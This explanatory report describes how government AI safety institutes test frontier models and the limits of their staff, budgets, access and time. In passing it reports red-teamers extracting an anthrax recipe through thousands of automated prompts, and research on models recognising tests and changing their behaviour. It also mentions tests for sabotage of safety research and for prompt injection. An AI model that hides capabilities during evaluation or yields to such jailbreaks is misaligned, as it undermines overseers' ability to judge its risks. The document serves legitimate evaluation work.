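# How government AI safety institutes test many frontier models with few staff and little time

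## The institutes, their resources and the kinds of test they run

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak protections, and reports its findings to officials and the companies that built the models. It focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Private companies own these models, so the institutes test them largely by agreement with the companies, and often get a model only shortly before its public release.

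Britain founded its institute in November 2023. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the idea goes back to a Downing Street meeting that year between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the three executives, and that they expected large consequences for jobs and national security. He announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. He argued that a public body was needed because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

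In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, under either name). The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. According to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, a reorganisation in July 2026 moved the institute from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

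The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

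Neither body can order a company to change a model or hold it back. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains that UK AISI gets early access under voluntary agreements with developers, and its researchers do not learn how the companies trained the leading models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that no US law obliges federal agencies or AI companies to listen to CAISI, and that the White House largely bypassed it in that year's disputes over model releases.

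The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having formed similar institutes, but gives no staff numbers or budgets. Australia's is the newest of those with a clear link to the British institute. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and the Australian centre opened the following year.

### What the testing is for

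UK AISI explained why it tests models in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Developers have a stake in the results of their own tests, so outside testing makes their safety claims easier to believe. Outside testers may also find weaknesses that the developer missed. Xander Davies, who leads a red team (a group that plays the attacker) at the institute, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

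Governments also want the results for themselves, because repeated tests show how fast capabilities are growing and give ministries some time to prepare. A state tester can also draw on sensitive knowledge about weapons and hostile groups, without which it is hard to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon.

UK AISI did not offer a safety certificate. It considered the science "too nascent" for independent tests to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe. That is a considerable concession from a body that mainly runs tests, and its methods explain much of it.

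### Staff and money

UK AISI had approximately 200 staff in June 2026, over 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advert for a new head. The rest work in policy, operations, delivery and national security. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but that figure probably covers only technical staff. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 also lists just over 100 technical staff, and states that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models.

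Those hundred or so people do not all test new models. According to its website, the AI Security Institute researches how to make AI systems behave as intended, how to control them if they don't, and how society can withstand misuse. It also runs grant programmes, one of which has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 outside teams. The number of people free to work on any one new model must therefore be well below a hundred.

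The institute has £66 million per financial year and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Its main settlement is £240 million, allotted in the government's Spending Review of June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. At £66 million a year, that would last a little over three and a half years. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, and the Budget confirmed it later that month. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the pledge alongside a run of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused during testing. The annual increase depends on how many years the money covers; over three years, it would be £40 million a year, or about 60 per cent.

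The American centre has much less. It received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the current year at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan, covering two years, from a federal technology fund. This difference explains most of the gap between two published comparisons. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the American funding, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the American centre has about one-eighth of the British budget. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is $88 million, just under six times $15 million and just under nine times $10 million.

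Transformer reports that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI but gives no headcount for either. CAISI had fewer than 67 people if Transformer was counting all 200 British staff, and nearer 30 if it was counting only technical staff. Transformer rates CAISI's staff highly, and they include Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But it observes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because developers decide what goes into those documents and may have left out findings from CAISI.

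Congress has been arguing over how much more to give the centre. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre needs "closer to $100 million a year", the figure in a draft of his broader AI bill.

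The committee stopped at $20 million, although its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for $100 million. Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what the centre would need. Both explanations may well be true. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected $20 million to pay for roughly the present work, "maybe a little bit better". A budget of $100 million would put the American centre slightly above UK AISI's current budget.

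Even with that much money, hiring would still be a problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the House committee in July 2026 that people with the skills to test models can easily earn more in the private sector. UK AISI has partly addressed this by adding a "technical allowance" to base salaries, which lets it offer more than ordinary government pay. In its September 2026 advert for the *Misuse Red Team*, most technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, almost half the total.

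This is good pay for a British public servant but poor pay for a leading AI researcher. The New York Times found that many of the institute's staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and that some called the job a "tour of duty". Kratsios used the same phrase for the people he hopes to attract. An institute that depends on people who stay only for a limited time will have to keep replacing experienced testers.

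### Four kinds of test

UK AISI uses four main methods, and they differ enormously in how much human time they take.

The automated question set needs the fewest resources. Software puts a fixed list of questions to the model, and another model marks the answers. For a question about why a certain laboratory procedure failed, for example, a biologist lists in advance the points a good answer must contain, and the marking model checks the reply against them. The institute uses scores from human experts to calibrate the marking. This method covers a wide range of material quickly, but it bears little resemblance to how people use chatbots, and the AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

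Agent tasks also run automatically, but they require the model to act. An agent is a model that works step by step with software tools, and its scaffold is the program that gives it those tools and returns the results. UK AISI makes heavy use of a format from hacking competitions in which testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a target computer system. The agent passes if it finds the flag, so nobody has to read the whole attempt to score it. These tasks range from short puzzles to very long ones. In one simulated attack on a company network, an agent has to complete 32 steps, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours in total.

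In an expert session, specialists test the model themselves, sometimes with automated tools. The New York Times watched one in spring 2026, in which four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused their direct requests. They then used their own program to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. On another occasion, the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. These sessions require people who know what to ask for and can recognise a dangerous answer, and such people are scarce.

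In scripted expert sessions, the experts take the model through the known steps of a particular crime. In unscripted ones, they start from a broad aim, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. Either way, the institute usually tests each scenario only once. One success proves that a failure is possible, but it gives almost no information about how often the failure would happen.

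Uplift studies test whether access to a model changes what people can do. For example, two groups of volunteers might plan the same harmless laboratory procedure, one with an internet search engine and the other with the model as well. The uplift is how much better the second group does. A model might write impressive answers in an automated test but add nothing to what an ordinary search would find, and only a comparison like this would reveal that. It is hard to find tasks that are safe to set but still informative about dangerous ones. The studies are also slow and need careful design, so the institute cannot run one for every risk, but it can use the results to decide what level of capability should cause concern and then watch for that level with quicker tests.

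UK AISI aims to start with the quick methods and use the slow ones when something worrying or surprising turns up.

### Elicitation and safeguards

A model's score depends a good deal on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows the best the model can do. Testers might reword the question, build a better scaffold, or change the "temperature", a setting that makes the output more predictable or more varied. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on tasks like those in the test.

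If testers do too little of this, they underestimate what the model can do. They overestimate it if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so UK AISI keeps separate tasks for the two purposes, as machine-learning researchers ordinarily do. Underestimation is the more serious danger, and in October 2024 the institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

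Safeguards also make it harder to test what a model can do. These are measures that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or filtering out certain answers. When a model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, a tester cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or a safeguard stopped it. UK AISI therefore asks developers for a "Helpful Only" version, without the usual training to refuse, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wants to be able to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model.

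Testers can use the Helpful Only version to measure what somebody could get from the model if every safeguard failed, and the public version to measure how much effort it takes to make the safeguards fail. An institute that gets only the public version has to break the safeguards before it can measure the underlying capability, so a low score may mean only that the testers failed to break them.

### Why a good result is not a certificate

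Even with every version of the model and plenty of time, testers would face several obstacles to certification. One is covering all the relevant abilities. UK AISI found that the same model could perform very differently in different areas of cyber security, so poor performance in one area doesn't imply poor performance in the others. Another is that nobody can safely test the most serious harms directly. Testers have to use harmless stand-ins, and then show with the help of specialists that success at the stand-in is evidence about the real thing.

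To assess the risk from a model, evaluators have to measure its capabilities accurately and also work out how those capabilities could lead to harm. For example, they have to work out how skill at writing code would contribute to an attack on a power grid, and what else the attacker would need. The AI Security Institute had begun to map such paths in 2024. It was still trying to set thresholds in advance for which test results should trigger action, and without agreed thresholds the tests have no pass mark.

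Models may also behave differently when tested. The institute raised the possibility that someone could manipulate a future system into failing particular tasks, and by 2026 its researchers were studying whether models recognise a test and change their behaviour. Results can also go out of date. If a developer connects a released model to web search, or an outsider publishes a better scaffold, the model may be able to do things it could not do when tested.

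UK AISI wrote most of this in 2024, and the field has grown since. But in November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent testing, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for checking how safely agents act in the real world, even when they are only booking a flight. Earlier methods checked whether the agent ended up booking the right flight. An agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass that check, and nobody would know without reading the steps it took.

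## How many models arrive and how long the testers have

UK AISI has tested a little over one model a month on average. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, just over two years after it started. The American centre's total looks higher. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

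CAISI reports a higher total with far fewer people, but the two totals measure different things. The British total is the number of models, while the American one is the number of evaluations, and a single model can have several. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has one section on CAISI's biology tests and another on its cyber assessment. NIST does not explain how CAISI counts evaluations, but if CAISI counts those two separately, that one model added two to its total.

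Both totals also seem to mix tests before release with tests after it. The UK government describes the institute's work as covering both, and NIST mentions both kinds just before it gives its total. Staff can test a released model when they have time, but a test before release has to finish early enough for the developer to act on the results. The totals therefore give little idea of how many models an institute can test by a deadline.

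A more useful figure would be throughput, the number of models an institute can test to a stated depth in a given period. Neither institute publishes this figure, and the British government is reluctant even to name the models being tested. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

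### The releases of September 2026

In September 2026 alone, three companies launched or announced at least six large models. The testing details come from ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

| Date | Model | Developer | Testing by UK AISI |
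|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | No access before release (ITPro) |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested before public release (ITPro) |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly withheld at the White House's request (ITPro) |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly withheld at the White House's request (ITPro) |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Testing under way by 12 October (Infosecurity Magazine) |

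At UK AISI's average pace up to December 2025, testing six models would take about five months. Its present pace is probably faster, since Beaumont said it tested more systems in 2025 than ever before. But the models don't arrive at regular intervals. Three of the six came out on the same day, and an institute that could comfortably test six models over half a year may be unable to test three in the same week.

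The list also shows how vague "before release" has become. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon. In October, after Google had announced Argon, Narayan said the institute was testing it. Some institutes might reasonably record that as a test before release, because the public could not yet use the model freely, but others might not.

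### Published testing windows

The testing window is the time between when testers get access to a model and when their findings are due to its developer. In their two joint reports of 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, the British and American institutes wrote only that they had tested for a "limited period". Anthropic's later *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor for Opus 4.6 both give the length of the window. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which the blogger miclchen compiled published access times with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked them.

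| Model and release date | Institute | Published length | Version received | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 22 September, 7 days before release | Early snapshot | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | Early snapshot | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not stated | Anthropic |
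| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Early snapshot | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window | Not stated | Anthropic |

A snapshot is a copy of the model that the developer saves during training, so an early one can differ from the model the public gets.

The table covers only Anthropic models. miclchen's compilation doesn't give the length of either institute's tests of any OpenAI or Google DeepMind model, and miclchen warns that many developers who used outside testers never disclosed how long the testers had. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director in 2026, confirmed in a letter to a Commons committee chair that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but ITPro doesn't give the length of that test. The testing periods for OpenAI and Google models could be longer or shorter than those in the table.

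The time testers get may vary a great deal, even at one company. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, got its first version of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and spent three weeks evaluating the model. Earlier that year, it had a version of GPT-4.5 for only 7 days. METR is not a government body, but its experience is a reason not to assume that every institute gets about a week.

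The published testing times may cover only part of an institute's work on a model. UK AISI spent its three working days on Opus 4.6 mainly testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it inside the company. Another team may have tested the model's safeguards or cyber skills at a different time, so the three days in the table may not be the institute's total for Opus 4.6.

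Even so, three working days is very little by the AI Security Institute's own standards. In 2024 it estimated that a light round of automated tests would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking the results and writing the report. It expected its most thorough testing to take several weeks. Three days is therefore enough to run automated tests but leaves hardly any time to look into a surprising result.

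The developer also needs time to respond to what the testers find. UK AISI's eight days of testing Opus 4.5 ended around 20 November, and Anthropic released the model on the 24th. If the testers had found something serious on the last day, Anthropic would have had about four days to fix it or postpone the launch.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most types of serious risk and most methods of testing, as miclchen notes. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. METR had about that long between first access to GPT-5 and its release, while UK AISI's testing of Opus 4.6 took three days.

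The code's figure is a guideline, since its wording allows less time for some risks and methods. The code also doesn't give UK AISI or CAISI any right to access a model. Even the EU, which has a binding AI law, had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to a Mythos model, and PPC Land reported that the EU also needed American permission.

### How the institutes get access

*Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed with several governments in November 2023 to submit frontier models for testing before release. Since then the UK government has signed broader memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with UK AISI. Google DeepMind and the institute have a research partnership that covers shared data and joint publications.

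Some companies have kept their promises better than others. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that UK AISI was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). That list does not include xAI or Meta. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, and de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had not shared it with any organisation outside the United States.

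In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, and they allow testing on classified systems. Staff from other parts of government can take part. NIST says developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

CAISI's agreements with three more companies widened its access to frontier models, but its annual appropriation stayed at $10 million. Each new partner can bring it several models a year to test, often with little notice.

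Within weeks, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The White House was still completing a new presidential order on early access at the time. Removing the announcement did not by itself end the agreements, and CAISI continued to evaluate models internally.

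### The American 30-day limit

President Trump signed that executive order on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days to examine their most capable models, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). A company could offer three days, or refuse altogether, without breaking the order. The order expressly bars its use to create a compulsory licensing or approval scheme.

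An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign on 21 May, had allowed 90 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found that the shorter period was the only substantive change in the version he signed, and attributed his reluctance to concern about stifling innovation. A month's delay can be expensive for a developer when competitors release new models every few weeks. Thirty days would still give testers much more time than the windows in the table, if companies granted it.

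The order could delay a launch by more than a month. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the government's time with the model comes before the developer shares it with trusted partners, and that public release usually follows the partner stage. Government testers therefore start earlier but may receive a less finished model.

It is less clear how much of that time CAISI would get. According to CIO Dive, the Homeland Security and Treasury departments, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and NIST had 60 days under the order, until about 1 August, to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal they thought the order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group. If several agencies want to examine the same model within the same 30 days, they may have to split the time or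 work in parallel.

### Whether testing should be a legal duty

Britain has been considering a compulsory scheme for years. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year to turn the companies' voluntary promises of early access into legal obligations. The bill had still not appeared by March 2025. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, suggested that ministers might be delaying it to stay close to the Trump administration, and Labour sources told The Guardian much the same.

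In his July 2026 evidence, Narayan defended the voluntary system but said the government's approach could eventually include legislation. The case for a law became easier to make in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, as arguing that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". The article also includes the opposing argument that one missing model may be a one-off decision. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier and had received Mythos Preview from Anthropic in April.

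The reports later that month about Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models make the single-decision explanation harder to accept, but they also show a weakness in the legal remedy. If the White House asks an American company to keep a model from foreign testers, a British law would leave the company facing conflicting demands from two governments, and it might release the model late in Britain or not at all. Narayan seemed to recognise this in October, when he told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. He was nevertheless confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation.

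Lawmakers would also have to define what a company must submit. eWeek points out that a duty could cover the model alone, or the model together with the tools, passwords and network access that turn it into a working agent. A duty covering only the model would be simpler to enforce, though the full agent would be closer to what customers use. But a developer may offer the same model in many such setups, and an institute could not test them all.

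None of the measures before Parliament in autumn 2026 clearly settles the question of access to models. Alex Sobel MP introduced a private member's bill in September that would ban artificial superintelligence outright, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The government's planned changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill deal with reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, which happen after testing would have been most useful. For now, access is still negotiated. Narayan described weeks of talks with the US government and the companies to "retain access" to the most powerful models, in a speech covered by The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

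### Choosing which models to test

UK AISI cannot examine every release closely, so it has concentrated on models that it expects to match or surpass the best existing ones. It has to judge this before testing them, and one clue is the amount of computing power used in training, because models trained with more tend to be more capable. The institute acknowledged in 2024 that this rule could miss other systems that pose risks, and said it wanted a better way to spot worrying jumps in ability.

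By this rule, many new models would be a low priority for testing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) states that it is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. An institute that had tested Fable 5 thoroughly could reasonably run only a few automated checks on Opus 5.

A model can improve overall and still get worse in one respect. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several tests of agents, including tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed the gap in practice, but someone who looked only at general capability would have had no reason to check for it.

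Since results can go out of date after release, the AI Security Institute also wanted to retest models after significant changes, such as adding new tools, improving scaffolds, letting a model read much longer documents or allowing customers to train it further. In 2024 the institute said a more sophisticated approach would include this retesting, so it was still an ambition then. Retesting would add greatly to the workload, because every model already tested could need testing again.

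Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. An institute can test such a model without the developer's permission and without a deadline from the developer. But if the institute finds something dangerous after release, nobody can recall the copies. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability.

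Tests like this also help CAISI inform the government about international competition in AI, which is another purpose of its agreements. A model behind the frontier may still be worth testing because the results show how far behind the competition is. The American criteria for early access under the executive order are harder to assess from outside because the government planned to use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify.

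### Late and changed versions

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so testers may receive a different version from the one released. If the launch date is fixed, each day's delay in handing over a version leaves one day less for testing. For example, according to miclchen, METR received OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 28 August and 3 September 2024. It finished testing both on 9 September, so it had 12 days for the first and 6 for the second.

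A replacement version can use up testing time even if it arrives promptly. The testers have to run the automated suites again to check whether the earlier scores still hold. If the new version responds to prompts or uses its tools differently, they may also have to redo some of the elicitation. Expert sessions are the hardest to repeat, since the specialists may no longer be available.

Snapshots of the same model can differ considerably. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.5 did better in weapons-related tests and others in cyber or autonomy tests, so it judged what the model could do by the highest score from any snapshot. An outside tester who has one snapshot for a week cannot do that, and may receive the one that is weakest in the area under test.

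The final Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot UK AISI had tested, and mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic compared the two and saw no significant change in behaviour related to sabotage, so it expected UK AISI's tests would still find no sabotage. Anthropic's inference is reasonable, but the evidence is better for Opus 4.6, because UK AISI itself later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model.

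Apollo Research, another outside tester, had a different difficulty with Opus 4.6, which often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic gave Apollo one version on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, ten days before release. Apollo concluded that it would need substantial new experiments to learn much about the model's real tendencies. Those would have taken a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. A later launch might have helped Apollo more than an earlier copy of the same model, since it needed time to design new tests.

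UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model that is similar enough to the final one. Anthropic does something like this with its own slow tests. For Opus 4.5, it ran expert red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier Helpful Only version, then used automated scores to check that this version performed as well as the released model. An institute could do the same if it got the final version early enough to repeat the automated tests. It would also have to decide how large a difference in scores would make the earlier expert work unreliable, which UK AISI still regarded as an open scientific question in 2024.

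## Work done before access to the model begins

UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is too little time to design new tests, find people to compare the model with and write a full report. The institute does as much as it can before a model arrives so that its staff can start running tests as soon as they have access.

In 2024, the AI Security Institute described a process it calls preregistration, a term from other fields of research, where scientists settle their aims and methods before collecting any data. Staff design the experiments and draft the report, and reviewers, including research directors and outside advisers, ask for changes. The institute approves both the design and the draft before anyone starts connecting the new model to its systems, because the reviewers' comments would be hard to act on once testing had started.

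Staff can draft much of the report before there are any results. They can explain the risk, describe the tasks and lay out empty charts. They also write down the kind of headline claim they expect to make, such as "The model solved X% of the tasks, compared with Y% for the best earlier model."

| Part of the work | Settled before access | Left until the model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The risk, how it could lead to harm, earlier research | Nothing |
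| Tasks and scoring | Task descriptions, baselines, marking rules | The model's answers and marks |
| Elicitation | Rules for tuning prompts and tools and for getting past safeguards | Final prompts, tool setup and settings such as temperature |
| Results | Method of analysis, layout, expected kinds of claim | The findings |

Writing most of the report before access begins could save a good deal of time, because checking the results and writing them up can take longer than a light round of automated tests. Somebody still has to check the actual results, though, and a hurried team with a nearly finished report may overlook behaviour that doesn't fit any of the claims it expected to make.

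*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls preregistration best practice, in almost the same words that UK AISI used in 2024. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including Britain and the United States. Its guidance draws on its members' own work, so the endorsement is a sign of agreement between governments and not independent evidence that the method works.

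### Why the final prompts have to wait

A prompt that gets the best performance from one model may do little for another. In mid-2025, UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* described existing methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. The institute had just spent two months getting its teams to use a common checklist, which includes choosing a suitable baseline, running a small pilot study and fixing glaring failures before drawing conclusions. Researchers also record what didn't work so that colleagues don't waste time trying it again.

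Testers can't learn from the checklist which prompt will suit a model they have never used. The developer may be able to help, since its staff have usually been testing the model for some time. The AI Security Institute asks for technical discussions before and during testing about what the model can do, which elicitation methods suit it and how it scored on the developer's own tests. If the developer shares this information early, testers can avoid having to rediscover it during the access window.

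### Inspect

UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a software framework it released publicly in 2024. An Inspect task has three parts. The dataset is a list of questions or problems, each with a correct answer or instructions for marking. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model, and the scorer marks the answer.

The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* gives a simple example, based on a psychological test of whether a person can recognise that someone else holds a false belief. In one question, Chloe moves some boots from the bathtub to the pantry after Jackson has left the room, and the model must identify where the boots were at the beginning. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, then prompts it to criticise that answer. The scorer uses a model to compare the final answer with the correct one, "bathtub".

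A solver can be much more complicated than this. For an agent test, it might be a scaffold with tools for running code or searching the web. Inspect also has a solver that gives a computing task to a person, so testers can collect human results on the same task.

Testers can run a task on a different model by changing the model's name in a one-line command, though a new provider may also require an access key and a small software package. They can therefore write a task months in advance and try it on public models. This lets them find faults, such as a scorer that marks correct answers as wrong, before the testing window opens.

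Inspect keeps the questions, solver and marking separate, which also helps with elicitation. The International Network advises evaluators to mark every model's answers the same way, but accepts that prompts may have to differ when testing the most a model can do. With Inspect, testers can adapt the solver to a new model without changing the questions or marking.

Other organisations, including government bodies, have adopted Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on it. According to NIST, CAISI has worked with the developers of Inspect Scout, a companion tool that helps evaluators analyse the records of a test.

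Sharing the software also gives the institute tests it didn't have to write. Inspect Evals, a companion collection that UK AISI created with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, had over 70 evaluations when *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) described it, and more than 200 by June 2026. These public tests save a great deal of work, but developers' training data may contain the questions, which can inflate a model's score. An institute therefore still needs private tests for the results that matter most.

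### The Engineering Playbook

Inspect defines a test, but a large agent test also needs computers to run on, somewhere safe to execute the agent's code and a reliable connection to the model. UK AISI found that most teams build this machinery from scratch and rarely document it. In June 2026 it published its own methods as the Engineering Playbook, which has five layers:

- **Evaluate** is the testing framework itself, designed to give repeatable results that testers can compare across companies' models.
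- **Isolate** covers sandboxes, the closed environments in which agents run code. The more dangerous the work, the stricter the containment.
- **Connect** sits between researchers and the companies whose models they use. It records requests and controls spending.
- **Run** gives each researcher a machine, data and computing power.
- **Scale** provides enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models.

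The institute needs to build most of this only once and can reuse it for each new model. A small team can then start many automated attempts without setting up each one by hand, which considerably increases throughput.

Closed models usually run on the developer's computers, and developers limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time, so an institute's own computing power doesn't determine how fast it can test one. Inspect can run many attempts in parallel, and its documentation explains how to adjust this to stay under such limits. If a developer sets a low limit for an unreleased model, even a well-prepared test suite may run slowly. Testers would benefit from agreeing on the limit with the developer before access begins.

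### Baselines from people and public models

The AI Security Institute develops baselines for all its tests, using either people or other leading models, because a score means little by itself. A score of 60 per cent on a new set of cyber tasks would be alarming if the best earlier model had scored 20 per cent and experts 50, but much less so if every model of the past year had scored about 60.

Human baselines take a long time to collect. The institute has to decide whether the participants should be experts or beginners, which depends on the kind of attacker it is worried about. It also has to decide how much time they get, whether they may use the internet and whether to pay them for good results. Participants who lose interest will make the model look better by comparison, so the testers may need to check that they are paying attention. Little of this work would fit into a week, but it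 can all be done without the new model.

For the other kind of baseline, the institute periodically runs its automated and agent tests on publicly available models. It has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of each model. UK AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If testers had months to refine prompts for an old model but only three days with its successor, the comparison could hide much of the real progress. It would exaggerate the progress if they ran the old model with basic prompts and carefully tuned the new one.

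### Separating practice tasks from scored tasks

UK AISI keeps the tasks it uses for tuning prompts apart from those it uses for scoring. The International Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three groups with no overlap:

- two to five tasks for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves;
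- about 70 to 80 per cent for tuning prompts and settings;
- about 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, which testers should not look at while tuning.

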